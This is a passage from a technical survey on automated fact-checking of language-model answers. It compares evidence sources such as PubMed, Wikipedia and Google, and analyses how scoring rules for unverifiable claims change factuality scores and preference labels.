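Vladika and Matthes ran the most direct comparison of PubMed, Wikipedia and Google. They used the same verifier and changed only the source of evidence. Two of their four datasets contain claims from research papers, one contains health questions from the public, and one contains claims from Twitter. The table gives F1 scores out of 100, which combine how many claims the system accepted correctly with how many true ones it missed. The PubMed and Wikipedia scores come from a search that matches meaning rather than exact words.

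| Dataset | Claims | PubMed | Wikipedia | Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciFact (research papers) | 693 | 76.8 | 75.4 | 82.7 |
| PubMedQA (research papers) | 890 | 74.5 | 73.2 | 78.5 |
| HealthFC (questions from the public) | 327 | 72.0 | 76.5 | 74.5 |
| CoVert (tweets) | 264 | 76.2 | 82.5 | 72.3 |

PubMed beat Wikipedia by little more than a point on the research claims, even though those claims come from papers in PubMed. With a keyword search, Wikipedia beat PubMed on PubMedQA as well (73.1 to 70.3), while PubMed won on the tweets (79.5 to 75.2). The conclusion that PubMed suits technical claims and Wikipedia suits popular ones is plausible, but the scores support the part about Wikipedia better than the part about PubMed. Google's high scores on the research claims are misleading because, as Vladika and Matthes point out, it could find the exact sentence a claim was based on.

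Wikipedia's advantage on everyday questions probably comes from its editors, who summarize research and often cite systematic reviews. The verifier wrongly accepted the claim that regular vitamin C prevents colds when PubMed returned a sentence about its effect on their length and severity. Wikipedia had a sentence stating directly that vitamin C does not prevent colds. Wikipedia did worse on more specific questions. Its article on the weight-loss drug semaglutide lists many side effects without identifying the most common, whereas a PubMed abstract reported that digestive side effects were more common with the drug than with a placebo.

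Vladika and Matthes left out every claim marked "not enough information", because the datasets define that label differently, and their verifier had to choose between supported and refuted. Their scores therefore measure how often a source led to the right verdict on the remaining claims, but not how many claims it left unresolved, which also matters for preference labeling.

*MedScore* comes closer to labeling because it scores whole answers. Huang and colleagues took 300 questions from a Reddit forum where verified doctors reply, and had a language model rewrite each reply to explain terms and add sympathy without changing the advice. On average, the doctor's original reply supported 93% of the claims in the rewritten answer, while a corpus of PubMed abstracts, medical textbooks and the clinical reference StatPearls supported 63%. The answers were the same in both cases, so the 30-point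 gap comes from the source and the search. Huang and colleagues found that claims were wrongly rejected mainly because the corpus search returned no relevant passage.

Some of that gap does not reflect medical knowledge, because the doctor's reply contains statements about the conversation itself, such as "I spoke with your doctor", that could never appear in a textbook. In a small sample of 39 claims that annotators examined, 6 were of this kind. If that share is typical, such statements could account for up to half of the gap.

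Huang and colleagues also planned to include Wikipedia in the corpus but removed it because searches sometimes returned the plots of medical dramas. As a result, no version of the experiment shows how the same answers would score against Wikipedia.

The results also depend heavily on how the program searches the corpus. Huang, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Retrieval-Based Open-Ended Evaluation Fail?*, a follow-up by several of the same researchers, checked 677 claims from chatbot answers on mental health and prenatal care. They compared two search models using the same verifier, GPT-5.4, and the same 30.3 million passages from PubMed, StatPearls and textbooks. With MedCPT, a search model built for medicine, the verifier supported 65.0% of the claims and found no evidence for 26.0%. With Qwen3, a newer general-purpose search model, it supported 78.3% and found no evidence for 8.0%.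 *MedScore* had used MedCPT, so a better search would probably have raised its 63%.

More support does not necessarily mean better labels, since the verifier in the same study missed most of the errors that clinicians had identified. The 677 claims came from 225 sentences, of which five clinicians judged 86 to contain a factual error. Huang and colleagues counted an error as found if the verifier refuted at least one claim in the sentence. The verifier found 22 of the 86 errors using the medical corpus, 15 using Google, and 13 using Google Scholar, which searches academic papers. An overall test suggested that the three sources and a combined search differed (p = 0.036), but no pairwise difference remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

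One claim in the study illustrates why a medical corpus may find more errors than the web. The chatbot had written that dizziness on standing is also known as orthostatic hypotension. A clinician marked this as wrong because the term is a specific diagnosis. The corpus defines it as a measured drop in blood pressure that causes no symptoms in some patients, so the verifier refuted the claim. Google returned several respectable health sites, including one from UCLA Health that gave the medical term in brackets after "feeling dizzy when standing up", and the verifier accepted the claim on that basis. The site's everyday wording is fine for patients but too loose to settle a question of definition.

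Checking against the corpus still missed three quarters of the errors, partly because relevant passages often covered a different patient group or condition from the claim. A language model rated 200 passages from each search method and judged that only 27% of those from Qwen3 matched the claim's scope. The verifiers also made mistakes, including treating evidence as refuting a claim it did not contradict. This error appeared in about 6% of GPT-5.4's explanations and 22% of those from Gemma 3, a smaller open model.

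### A worked dosing example

Huang and colleagues use the claim that adults may take 400 mg of ibuprofen every six hours to illustrate how hard it is to check doses. Suppose three answers to a question about ibuprofen share nine correct claims, seven about its medical use and two about its discovery. The first adds the 400 mg claim. The second says adults may take 800 mg every two hours, which is a dangerous overdose. The third doesn't mention a dose.

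Suppose also that the encyclopedia article covers all nine shared claims but gives no dose, while the drug label covers the seven medical claims and allows 400 mg every four to six hours. Both sources are simplified for illustration. The resulting factual precision is as follows.

| Answer | Encyclopedia only | Drug label only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct dose | 9/10 = 0.90 | 8/10 = 0.80 | 10/10 = 1.00 |
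| Dangerous dose | 9/10 = 0.90 | 7/10 = 0.70 | 9/10 = 0.90 |
| No dose | 9/9 = 1.00 | 7/9 = 0.78 | 9/9 = 1.00 |

With the encyclopedia alone, the answers with the correct dose and the dangerous dose tie. FactTune discards ties, so training would never use the comparison that matters most for a patient. The answer without a dose beats both, and a model trained on those pairs would learn to leave doses out. A cautious developer might want that, but here it would happen only because the encyclopedia doesn't give the dose.

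With the drug label as the source, the correct answer ranks above both the answer with the dangerous dose and the answer with no dose. Every answer gets a lower score, though, because the label contains nothing about who discovered ibuprofen. With both sources, the correct answer and the answer with no dose get the same score, and both rank above the dangerous one.

Finding the right document might not be enough. A medical passage may give the dose as 5–10 mg per kilogram of body weight, as in the example from Huang and colleagues. A 400 mg dose is within the resulting 350–700 mg range for a 70 kg adult, but the verifier has to assume a weight and do the multiplication to check this. Otherwise, it may label the claim unverifiable, and the first two answers would tie again.

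### What a narrow corpus leaves out

A specialist corpus can lack evidence for claims in its own field, depending on where the claims come from. Huang and colleagues measured how much of the evidence behind four existing datasets of medical claims was in their medical corpus of 30.3 million passages. By comparing document titles, they found about 90% of the evidence for SciFact and 81% for an extended version of it, both drawn from research abstracts. The figure was 42% for HealthVer, which is built from health questions that people search for online, and 14% for CovidFact, a set of pandemic claims that relies on news sites and other web pages. These figures probably understate how many of the claims can be checked against the corpus, because other documents in it may support the same claims.

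Law has even narrower references. *CaseFacts* (2026) tests whether systems can check plain-language legal claims against US Supreme Court decisions. Those decisions are a good basis for checking claims about what the US Constitution permits, but they would leave most claims about tenants' rights in Ohio or employment law in France unverifiable, even if the collection included more of the court's decisions.

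Someone therefore has to choose a corpus for each prompt, or write a program that does. *The Choice of Knowledge Base in Automated Claim Checking* (2021) tried to automate the choice among Wikipedia, scientific abstracts, *New York Times* articles and Google. Across six claim-checking tasks, accuracy averaged 37% with Wikipedia and 47% with Google, but Wikipedia did better on some tasks. The method chooses a source for each task without using correct answers. Chatbot training prompts are harder to sort because they arrive mixed together, and one prompt can cover several fields. For example, a runner might ask whether ibuprofen is safe during a marathon and whether the rules of the sport allow it. A medical corpus covers only the first part. Developers could also search several sources at once, as *Contradiction to Consensus* (2026) does with Wikipedia, PubMed and Google.

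The choice of corpus matters less for preference pairs than for labels based on a fixed score. Both answers in a pair are checked against the same corpus, so a source that lowers both scores equally leaves their order unchanged. With a fixed threshold, such as FactAlign's 0.75, the same drop can change an answer's label. The average scores in *MedScore* were 93% against the doctor's reply and 63% against the medical corpus, one above that threshold and one below it. The comparison is only approximate because FactAlign's score also depends on the number of claims, but a threshold suited to one corpus could cause most good answers to be labeled undesirable with another.

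### Training with specialist references

FactTune checked its medical answers against Wikipedia, but more recent projects use specialist references in training. *Baichuan-M3* (2026), a report on a medical language model, describes reinforcement learning in which a search program looks up each claim in clinical guidelines and other authoritative sources until it judges the evidence sufficient. One training step can produce thousands of claims, so the developers store verdicts and reuse them for repeated claims, which cuts outside searches by about 85%.

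*G-CARL* (2026) trains a model to explain medical reports to patients and checks its claims against drug labels, textbooks and clinical guidelines. If these contain no explicit evidence, a claim can still count as supported when it reflects established medical consensus and doesn't conflict with medical knowledge. This protects true statements that are too basic to appear in any guideline. In such cases the verifier relies on its own knowledge, so if it is wrong about the consensus, it would reward the model for making the same mistake.

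The narrowest reference is a single patient's medical record, which *Coverage-Controlled Preference Mining from Noisy Claim Verification for Evidence-Grounded Generation* (2026) uses to label pairs of summaries for DPO. A true statement about diabetes in general would count as unsupported unless the record contained it, which makes sense for a summary but not for a medical chatbot. The share of unsupported claims fell from 10.4% to 1.6% on 48 development prompts. The 1.6% is probably optimistic, because the researchers chose the model version with the lowest share on those same prompts, subject to limits on how short or poor its summaries could become.

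None of these projects trained a second copy of the model with labels from a general source. No published study appears to have compared copies of the same starting model trained on the same answers labeled from different corpora. It is therefore unknown whether labels from a medical corpus make a model more accurate than labels from Wikipedia would. The existing experiments measure how the source changes the scores of finished answers. The ibuprofen example suggests how that could change what a model learns about doses, but this seems to be untested.

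## How is an unverifiable claim scored, and when does that flip the label?

In the ibuprofen example, when the encyclopedia was the only source, the answer with no dose won because factual precision, S/T, gives an unverifiable claim no credit, just as if the source had refuted it. Other rules score unverifiable and refuted claims differently, so switching rules can reverse a preference pair even when the answers, source and verdicts stay the same.

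Suppose two answers respond to the same prompt. Answer A makes 10 claims. The source supports 6, refutes 1 and leaves 3 unverifiable. Answer B makes 6 claims, and the source supports 4 and refutes 2. B has a larger share of supported claims, but A has fewer refuted claims.

### Six scoring rules

Developers can count unverifiable claims as false and divide the number of supported claims by the total number of claims, S/T. They can also drop the unverifiable claims and divide the number of supported claims by the number that the source either supports or refutes, S/(S + R).

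Other rules are meant to be neutral toward unverifiable claims. One gives half credit for each. Another, the signed count, adds a point for each supported claim and subtracts one for each refuted claim, so unverifiable claims don't affect it. Two more rules penalize only refuted claims. One scores an answer by the share of its claims that the source doesn't refute, (S + U)/T. The other gives 1 to an answer with no refuted claims and 0 to any other.

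| Rule | Formula | Answer A | Answer B | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count as false | S/T | 6/10 = 0.60 | 4/6 = 0.67 | B |
| Drop | S/(S + R) | 6/7 = 0.86 | 4/6 = 0.67 | A |
| Half credit | (S + U/2)/T | 7.5/10 = 0.75 | 4/6 = 0.67 | A |
| Signed count | S − R | 5 | 2 | A |
| Share not refuted | (S + U)/T | 9/10 = 0.90 | 4/6 = 0.67 | A |
| All-or-nothing | 1 if R = 0, otherwise 0 | 0 | 0 | no pair |

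Only S/T, the score that FactTune uses, ranks B higher. That label could be right. If A's three unverifiable claims are made up, only 60% of A is true and B should be preferred. If they are facts that only a local newspaper reported, 90% of A is true.

### The assumption behind each ratio

Let q be the share of an answer's unverifiable claims that are actually true. If the other verdicts are right, the answer contains S + qU true claims, so its accuracy is

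(S + qU)/T.

Nobody knows q when labeling an answer, but four of the rules in the table amount to a guess at it. Counting unverifiable claims as false sets q = 0, half credit sets q = 1/2, and the share not refuted sets q = 1. Dropping them sets q = S/(S + R), which takes two lines to prove. Write p for S/(S + R), so that S = p(S + R). Then

S + pU = p(S + R) + pU = p(S + R + U) = pT,

and dividing by T gives (S + pU)/T = p = S/(S + R).

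Dropping the unverifiable claims therefore amounts to assuming that they are true as often as the claims in the same answer that the source supports or refutes, which for answer A is 86% of the time. This assumed rate varies from answer to answer and can be based on very few claims. An answer with one supported claim and nine unverifiable ones scores 1.0, and an answer with only unverifiable claims has no score, because S + R is zero.

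The label flips from B to A when q exceeds 2/9, or about 22%, because A's accuracy is 0.60 + 0.30q and B's is 2/3 whatever q is. A is therefore the more accurate answer if even one of its three unverifiable claims is true.

For many pairs, the label doesn't depend on q in this way. Suppose answer B has a larger share of supported claims than answer A. At q = 0, B wins. At q = 1, the score is one minus the refuted share, so A can win only if its refuted share is smaller than B's. The label can therefore flip only when one answer has both the larger supported share and the larger refuted share, as B does here. If B's refuted share were no larger than A's, B would win for every q below 1. It would also win if the developer dropped the unverifiable claims, unless neither answer had a refuted claim.

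The value of q also determines what an answer gains from one more claim that nobody can check. If its current score is s, the extra claim changes the score by

(q − s)/(T + 1).

Adding an unverifiable claim to an answer lowers its score if the claim gets no credit (q = 0), unless the score is already 0, and raises it if the claim gets full credit (q = 1), unless the score is already 1. Half credit raises scores below 0.5 and lowers those above. Leaving the claim out of the calculation keeps the score unchanged. For answer B, which scores 0.67, adding one unverifiable claim would change the score to 0.57 with S/T, 0.64 with half credit and 0.71 with the share not refuted. The scoring rule therefore affects whether a model has reason to include or avoid obscure details.

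### Scores that also depend on length

The signed count doesn't fit the formula because it isn't a share, but it is closely related to half credit. Since T = S + R + U, half credit can be rewritten as

(S + U/2)/T = 1/2 + (S − R)/(2T).

Half credit thus ranks answers by their signed count per claim, so the two rules give the same ranking when two answers have the same number of claims. The plain signed count also rewards length. An answer with 12 supported and 4 refuted claims scores 8, which beats the 7 scored by an answer with 7 claims, all supported. Under half credit, the shorter answer wins by 1.0 to 0.75.

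F1@K, the score that combines precision with recall, also depends on length. In *VERISCORE*, recall is the number of supported claims divided by K, up to a maximum of 1, and K is the median number of claims that models make in answers of that type. For biographies K is 26. As long as an answer has no more than K supported claims, the formula simplifies to

F1@K = 2S/(T + K).

With K = 26, answer A scores 12/36 = 0.33 and answer B scores 8/32 = 0.25. A wins because it has more supported claims, even though the rule counts its three unverifiable claims as false. An extra unverifiable claim would lower A's factual precision from 0.60 to 0.55, but its F1@26 only from 0.33 to 0.32.

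This depends on recall counting only supported claims. The formula printed in *FactAlign* counts all claims and sets K at 100, so one more unverifiable claim would raise A's score from 0.171 to 0.183. A short answer could therefore score higher by adding unverifiable claims.

### When a rule leaves no pair to train on

The all-or-nothing test ties answers A and B because both contain an error. Ties are also common when errors are rare. In the random sample of GPT-5-mini's encyclopedia articles, Wikipedia refuted 1.2% of claims. If refutations fell independently on ten claims per article, about 11% of articles would contain one, and in roughly four pairs in five neither article would. Both articles in such a pair would score 1 under the all-or-nothing test. They would also score 1 if unverifiable claims were dropped, provided each article had a supported claim. FactTune would lose these pairs.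 Refutations probably cluster in the worse articles, which would make ties even more frequent.

Chen and colleagues, who use the all-or-nothing test as a reward in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, give a related reason for not building DPO pairs from it: they consider this inefficient because the reward is always 0 or 1. Reinforcement learning has the same difficulty when all the answers in a group pass or all fail, but it samples new answers throughout training, so a later group may be mixed.

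S/T leaves far fewer ties, since the unverifiable share varies from answer to answer. In pairs without refuted claims, however, the higher score goes to the answer with the larger share of claims covered by the source. This gives a good label if the uncovered claims are invented, but if they are true, it penalizes the model for stating facts the source lacks.

A third answer, C, can rank first, second or last depending on the rule. Suppose it has 3 supported claims, 7 unverifiable ones and none refuted. It ranks first on the all-or-nothing test, with a score of 1, and also when unverifiable claims are dropped, with 1.0. The signed count ranks it second. It comes last under S/T, with 0.30, and narrowly last under half credit, with 0.65 against 0.67 for B. The verdicts alone can't show whether C is an excellent account of an obscure subject or mostly fiction.

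### What the published methods do

**Two-verdict scoring counts unverifiable claims as false.** Min and colleagues define their score by whether a given source supports a claim, and they deliberately leave aside whether the claim is true everywhere. S/T, the number of supported claims divided by the total, is correct under that definition. It becomes a problem when someone uses it as a label for truth. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version of the same checker, keeps this formula and its assumptions, including that whether a source supports a claim is beyond debate and that all claims matter equally.

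The freelancers in the original study could also mark a claim as irrelevant if it had nothing to do with the prompt or depended on an earlier unsupported claim. The instructions describe these as claims to remove from the biography without checking, but the published scores seem to include them in the total. For ChatGPT, 50.0% of the labels were "supported", 27.5% "not supported" and 8.3% "irrelevant", and the remaining 14.2% were refusals to answer. Its score of 58.3% equals 50.0 divided by the sum of the first three figures, and the same calculation reproduces the scores of the other two systems. Leaving out the irrelevant claims would raise ChatGPT's score to about 64.5% and Perplexity AI's from 71.5% to about 85%.

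SAFE checks relevance before it searches for evidence, so a claim it discards as irrelevant affects neither S nor T. This resembles dropping unverifiable claims, but SAFE discards the claim because it doesn't help answer the prompt. It doesn't discard relevant claims that Google can't confirm, and its extraction step can multiply them. Annotators for *VERISCORE* found that SAFE turned one statement about a museum into four overlapping claims: that Longwood House is a place, a Napoleonic museum, one of the best Napoleonic museums, and one of the best in the world. If a search confirmed only the first two, that one statement would add two unverifiable claims to the total.

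SAFE's extraction also produced statements such as "I am 1000% better" and "My grandpa assembled a TV", which no source could confirm or refute. Any of these that pass the relevance check lower the S/T score, but they would have no effect if unverifiable claims were dropped. Developers who count unverifiable claims as false therefore need a much better filter for uncheckable statements.

Annotators for *VERISCORE* labeled 320 claims as supported, refuted or inconclusive, while its score uses only two verdicts. The result depends heavily on how inconclusive claims are counted. The same verdicts give 55% under S/T (supported claims over all claims), 76% with half credit for inconclusive claims, and 95% with inconclusive claims dropped. The share of claims not refuted is 97%.

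After this study, *VERISCORE* merges contradicted and inconclusive claims into one "unsupported" category because annotators had found so few contradictions. Of the 144 claims in that category, 135 (94%) were inconclusive and only 9 were contradicted by evidence, so the "unsupported" label usually doesn't show that a claim is false.

Some inconclusive claims were too general to check, such as one that mentioned a 2019 systematic review in the journal *Nicotine & Tobacco Research* without identifying the review. Others were inconclusive because *VERISCORE* counts a claim as supported only if the evidence supports every part of it. For example, if the claim is that Jensen Huang founded NVIDIA in 1993 in California, and the search results confirm the founder and the year but not the state, the whole claim is inconclusive and receives no credit. A method that splits the sentence into three claims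 would record two as supported and one as unverifiable.

*VERISCORE* also classes the 7 claims with conflicting search results as inconclusive. There are nearly as many of these as there are contradicted claims (9), so the choice has some effect on scores under the stricter rules. If the developer drops the remaining inconclusive claims, counting all 7 as refuted would lower the score from 95% to 92%.

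Saeed and Razniewski, whose verifier for LLMpedia never treats missing evidence as a refutation, report both S/T and S/(S + R). On subjects with a Wikipedia article, GPT-5-mini's articles scored 68.4% on S/T and 97.1% on S/(S + R). The choice of score also changes the gap between models. On separate samples of each model's own subjects, GPT-5-mini led Llama-3.3-70B by 14 points on S/T (78.6% to 64.5%) but by less than 4 points on S/(S + R) (97.8% to 94.1%). Saeed and Razniewski call S/(S + R) "precision" and S/T the "true rate", whereas Min and colleagues call S/T "factual precision", so the "precision" figures in the two papers are not comparable.

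A few methods drop unverifiable claims during training. For example, *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trains a reward model only on claims that Wikipedia supports or refutes.

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* uses a binary reward that fails an answer if the verifier finds any contradiction with the retrieved text and passes it otherwise. The verifier reads the whole answer alongside eight excerpts, which a keyword search picks from up to ten saved web pages. Its instructions allow reasonable inferences and background information that the documents lack. A false claim therefore passes if nothing in those eight excerpts contradicts it. The number of unverifiable claims in an answer doesn't affect its reward.

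Chen and colleagues also tested a reward equal to the share of claims not contradicted, (S + U)/T. They expected it to reduce the noise from failed searches, because every answer gets the same reward when none of the retrieved documents is relevant. S/T also gives every answer the same reward in that case, a score of 0. The two rewards differ when the documents cover only some of the claims, which is more usual. S/T then favors the answer whose claims the search happened to cover, while (S + U)/T counts the missed claims as true.

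Another variant scores an answer 1 if its factual precision is at least 0.5 and 0 otherwise, counting unverifiable claims as false. Answers A and B would both score 1 and tie, though both fail the contradiction test.

Chen and colleagues evaluate their models by hallucination rate, defined as one minus factual precision, so a claim that wasn't penalized in training counts as an error in the test if the evidence doesn't support it. The binary reward still lowered that rate on long answers, from 61.9% to 37.5% for the larger of their two models. The test is stricter than the reward, so the improvement can't come simply from training and testing on the same rule.

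### Why a two-verdict verifier hides the choice

A verifier that answers only "supported" or "not supported" returns S and the sum R + U. For answer A, it would return 6 supported and 4 not supported whether the source refuted all four of those claims or none of them. Dropping the unverifiable claims would give 0.60 if the source refuted all four and 1.0 if it refuted none, and the all-or-nothing test would give 0 and 1 respectively. A user can't tell from the output which case applies, so S/T is the only rule in the table they can still use.

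The choice is easy to overlook because it doesn't appear as a setting. A developer who installs such a checker gets a score, called factuality or precision, that already counts missing evidence as an error. To change the rule, the developer would have to pay to run the verifier on every claim again with different instructions.

Unverifiable claims can also add to the score when there are only two verdicts. If the retrieved passages don't mention a claim, the automatic checker of Min and colleagues must still answer true or false, and it may rely on what the model learned in training. Each time it answers "true", an unverifiable claim is counted in S. The effective q is then the share of unverifiable claims that the checker labels true, and it can change when a developer switches to a newer model. This may partly explain why ChatGPT accepted more claims than human checkers did, even with Wikipedia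 passages in the prompt.

A separate verdict for unverifiable claims would make the scoring choice visible, but verifiers are worse at giving three verdicts than two. *VERISCORE* got poorer results from a prompt with three options than from one with two. *ElementCheck* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared three checkers on the same 2,468 sentences from chatbot answers, using balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on each type of verdict so that common types don't dominate. With refuted and unverifiable sentences merged, *VERISCORE* scored 0.744 and *ElementCheck*'s own checker 0.738, which was not a statistically significant difference. With three separate verdicts, *VERISCORE* scored 0.518 and *ElementCheck*'s checker 0.571, which was significant. Merging the verdicts had hidden that *ElementCheck*'s checker was better at distinguishing them, though neither checker was good at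 it, since guessing would score about 0.33.

The human check on LLMpedia also suggests that refutations are the least reliable verdicts. With Wikipedia as the evidence, the annotator agreed with 94% of the "insufficient" verdicts, 88% of the "supported" ones and 82% of the "refuted" ones. Across the whole sample, the verifier refuted 33 claims and the annotator refuted 24. The sample is small, but the verifier made these errors despite its explicit rule about missing evidence.

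The best practical argument for S/T is that it only requires separating supported claims from all others, so the score doesn't change when a verifier confuses refuted claims with unverifiable ones. All the other rules in the table give an unverifiable claim more credit than a refuted one, so that confusion can change their scores. If the verifier mistook answer A's one refuted claim for an unverifiable one, A would pass the all-or-nothing test and beat B, but its S/T would stay at 0.60.

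## Are unverifiable claims mostly true or mostly false?

The choice between these scoring rules depends on q, the share of unverifiable claims that are true, which few researchers have measured. Those who rechecked claims that a checker had left undecided found that from under a fifth to more than half were true, depending on the model, the questions and the source.

### Searching again for the open claims

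*VERISCORE* describes a small follow-up of this kind, in which the researchers randomly drew 15 of the claims that annotators had marked inconclusive (42.2% of the total) and opened the full pages behind the search results. Two were too vague to check, including one about archaeologists who unearthed Roman weapons near the Colosseum on a sweltering summer afternoon. A full page confirmed one claim, that Google Angular, a toolkit for building web applications, supports a technique called dependency injection. The search snippets hadn't mentioned that Google maintains Angular, but a notice at the bottom of the page did.

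The researchers ran further Google searches for the other 12 claims and found evidence on only one, that the chemical reactions in a battery slow down as it discharges. A popular science article weakly contradicted it, but only if the claim is about the moment when a battery starts to discharge. The other 11 remained unresolved, so anywhere from 1 to 12 of the 13 claims that were specific enough to check could be true. The exercise suggests that opening the page seldom settles a claim that the snippets left open, but it hardly narrows q.

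Annotators for *Factcheck-Bench* searched by hand and judged 125 of their 222 open claims (56%) to be true. This share is high partly because the first search was weak.

A third follow-up found mostly false claims. In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026), an automated checker returned "not enough information" for 30 claims from AVeriTeC, the dataset of real-world claims. The dataset gave only 6 of the 30 that label. It labeled 19 of the others refuted and 4 supported, so about 17% of the claims with a definite label were true. Across AVeriTeC and two datasets of Wikipedia claims, the checker returned "not enough information" for 34 claims that had a definite label. For 33 of them, the passages it read contained all the evidence it needed.

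The 17% probably reflects how AVeriTeC's claims were chosen. They come from fact-checking articles, and fact-checkers tend to pick claims they suspect are false. According to *Fact-check?* (2026), professional fact-checkers rated only 8.0% of the claims they checked as true. The figure was 73.7% at one outlet, Wisconsin Watch, which answers readers' questions with a yes or no. Nobody picks a chatbot's statements about a poet because they seem false, so q is likely to be higher for them than for AVeriTeC's claims.

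### A floor from comparing two sources

Amatya and colleagues checked biographies against both Wikipedia and the web, and their results give a rough minimum for q. The untrained model's average answer contained 22.1 claims that Wikipedia did not support, and the web supported about 7 of these (roughly 32%).

This estimate assumes that a claim with web support is true. The figure of 7 is also approximate, because it combines averages per answer with an agreement rate over claims. The 22.1 claims include some that Wikipedia contradicted, because the verifier gave only two verdicts. Removing those would raise the share, since contradicted claims are mostly false. Ignoring irrelevant padding, which made up at most 1.4 of the web-supported claims per answer, would lower the share to about a quarter.

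Three in ten is a minimum because none of the 15 claims that neither source supported are counted as true. It applies to a small model, people with Wikipedia articles, and a keyword search of a single article, which missed some supporting text.

Even this 32% floor is high enough to make A probably the more accurate answer. If each of A's three unverifiable claims independently has a 32% chance of being true, at least one would be true about 68% of the time, and one is enough to make A more accurate than B. Factual precision, S/T, is higher for B, so it would give the wrong label about two times in three.

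### What human checkers made of the rejections

The same researchers also checked the verifier by hand. Two of them independently judged 300 claims, 50 from the untrained model and 50 from each of the five trained versions, without seeing the automatic verdicts. They judged each claim using only up to ten web results, not their own knowledge. They could answer "supported", "not supported" or "cannot tell", and the comparison with *VERISCORE* counts "cannot tell" as unsupported.

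The two annotators agreed on 78% of the claims they both labeled, leaving 203 claims with a shared verdict. *VERISCORE* matched that verdict on 84% of them. The annotators agreed with it on 97% of the claims it accepted, but on only 65% of those it rejected. These percentages imply that it rejected about 80 of the 203 claims, and that the annotators found support for just under 30 of those.

For about 35% of the rejected claims, the search results contained supporting text that the verifier failed to recognize. A better verifier would fix those errors. For the rest, the annotators agreed that the results didn't support the claim, either because they contradicted it or didn't settle it. The audit can't show how many of the unsettled claims are true, because the annotators weren't allowed to look beyond the search results.

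If the 35% also held for the 15 claims per answer that neither source supported, about 5 of them would be true. With the 7 that the web confirmed, that would make 12 of the 22 claims that Wikipedia didn't support, or slightly more than half. This estimate is speculative because Amatya and colleagues sampled evenly from supported and unsupported claims and from relevant and irrelevant ones, so their sample doesn't have the same mix as an ordinary answer. The 35% also comes only from claims on which two people agreed.

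Some of the overturned rejections may have been right. *NewsBench* (2026), a study of AI news reporting, also found its AI judge more reliable when it confirmed claims than when it called them false. Fact-checkers then reviewed more than 200 cases in which the judge had called a claim false and experts had marked it true. In 60% of them, the judge was right or the claim was ambiguous. One claim was that "all restrictions" on Iran's missile program had expired, although some remained. If a second review of Amatya and colleagues' audit had the same result, the share of wrongly rejected claims would be well below 35%.

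### Why few refutations prove little

Saeed and Razniewski are more optimistic. They argue that models "remain right about what they assert" on obscure subjects. To test this, they sorted GPT-5-mini's encyclopedia articles by the number of links between each subject and the starting topic, since more distant subjects tend to be more obscure. The table covers only subjects with a Wikipedia article.

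| Links from the start | Subjects with an article | Supported | Refuted | Unverifiable | S/(S + R) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 of 10 | 94.0% | 2.0% | 4.0% | 97.9% |
| 2 | 184 of 200 | 84.6% | 1.1% | 14.4% | 98.7% |
| 3 | 168 of 200 | 80.3% | 0.6% | 19.1% | 98.7% |
| 4 | 134 of 200 | 72.6% | 1.4% | 26.0% | 97.7% |
| 5 | 111 of 200 | 69.0% | 1.2% | 29.8% | 97.6% |
| 6 | 102 of 200 | 56.0% | 1.0% | 43.0% | 96.5% |

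The supported share falls by 38 points between the first and last rows, while the refuted share never exceeds 2%.

A verifier needs evidence to refute a claim, just as it does to support one. Take 100 claims about subjects six links away, of which 56 are supported, 1 is refuted and 43 are unverifiable. The verdicts would be the same whether all 43 were true, making the model right 99% of the time, or all false, making it right 56% of the time. In the first case, Wikipedia would confirm 56 of the model's 99 true claims. In the second, it would contradict only 1 of the model's 44 false claims.

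The answer depends on how often Wikipedia contradicts a false claim. In the medical study by Huang, Dai and colleagues, the verifier found about one error in six (15 of 86) when it used Google. At that rate, one refuted claim would imply about six false claims in total, and nearly 90% of the 43 unverifiable claims would be true. That would largely support Saeed and Razniewski. But a single encyclopedia article on an obscure subject probably contradicts a smaller share of errors than a Google search on a medical topic. If it contradicts only 1 false claim in 23, about half of the 43 are false.

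Sources also contradict some kinds of error more easily than others. An article that gives a founding date contradicts every other date, but it rarely rules out an invented friendship, motive or minor award. *LLM-Generated Investment Research Memos Need Validation* (2026) audited 77,272 claims made by four AI agents and also found a low refuted share, between 1.2% and 1.8%. Wrong numbers accounted for 61% of the refuted claims from Codex, 79% of those from Claude and 88% of those from DeepSeek. The agents may make most of their mistakes with numbers, but numerical mistakes are also likely the easiest to contradict.

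The refuted share can be much higher when sources address the claims directly. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026) collected 1,913 claims from eleven models' answers to questions about misleading information on Japanese social media. Human annotators found 48.6% supported, 13.1% refuted and 29.2% impossible to settle. The remaining 9.1% were uncheckable statements such as opinions. One refuted claim was that calling an ambulance in Japan normally costs money, when the service is free according to a page from an approved source.

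Of the claims that the annotators could settle, 21% were false. Dropping the unsettled claims would therefore mean assuming that 79% of them are true. For GPT-5-mini's articles, it would mean assuming that about 97% are true. None of the follow-up searches found a true share that high, although they used other models and questions. A lack of search results doesn't explain the unsettled claims, since Niwa and colleagues had an average of 9.4 pages from approved websites for each claim, and only two claims had none.

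Saeed and Razniewski's data also give some evidence that the model makes more mistakes on obscure subjects. Among the claims that Wikipedia could settle, the refuted share rises from 1.3% at three links to 3.5% at six. These percentages are based on few refuted claims, so the trend could be partly chance.

A separate experiment on GPT-5-mini also suggests that some unverifiable claims are guesses. When the model first wrote a fact sheet limited to facts it rated at least 75% certain, the unverifiable share of its claims fell from 6.0% to 3.4% and the refuted share from 4.5% to 3.6%. When it instead had a larger reasoning budget, the unverifiable share rose to 7.3% and the refuted share to 8.2%. Saeed and Razniewski think that longer reasoning added speculative detail. If the unverifiable claims were all things the model knew but Wikipedia lacked, their share would have no obvious reason to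 rise and fall with the refuted share. The fact sheet may also have lowered the unverifiable share by steering the model towards prominent facts, which Wikipedia is more likely to include.

### What models know about rare facts

Errors are also likely to be more common on obscure subjects because models learn facts from repetition. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, reports that learning a rare fact often takes disproportionately more training data than learning a common one. Models that haven't learned a rare fact frequently write a fluent false statement instead of stating that they lack the information.

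*The Chronicles of RiDiC* (2026), which tests long answers about entities of varying popularity, found that factuality scores correlate strongly with popularity. Llama and Qwen models scored about twice as high on frequently mentioned entities as on rare ones. GPT-5 had the highest scores at every level of popularity.

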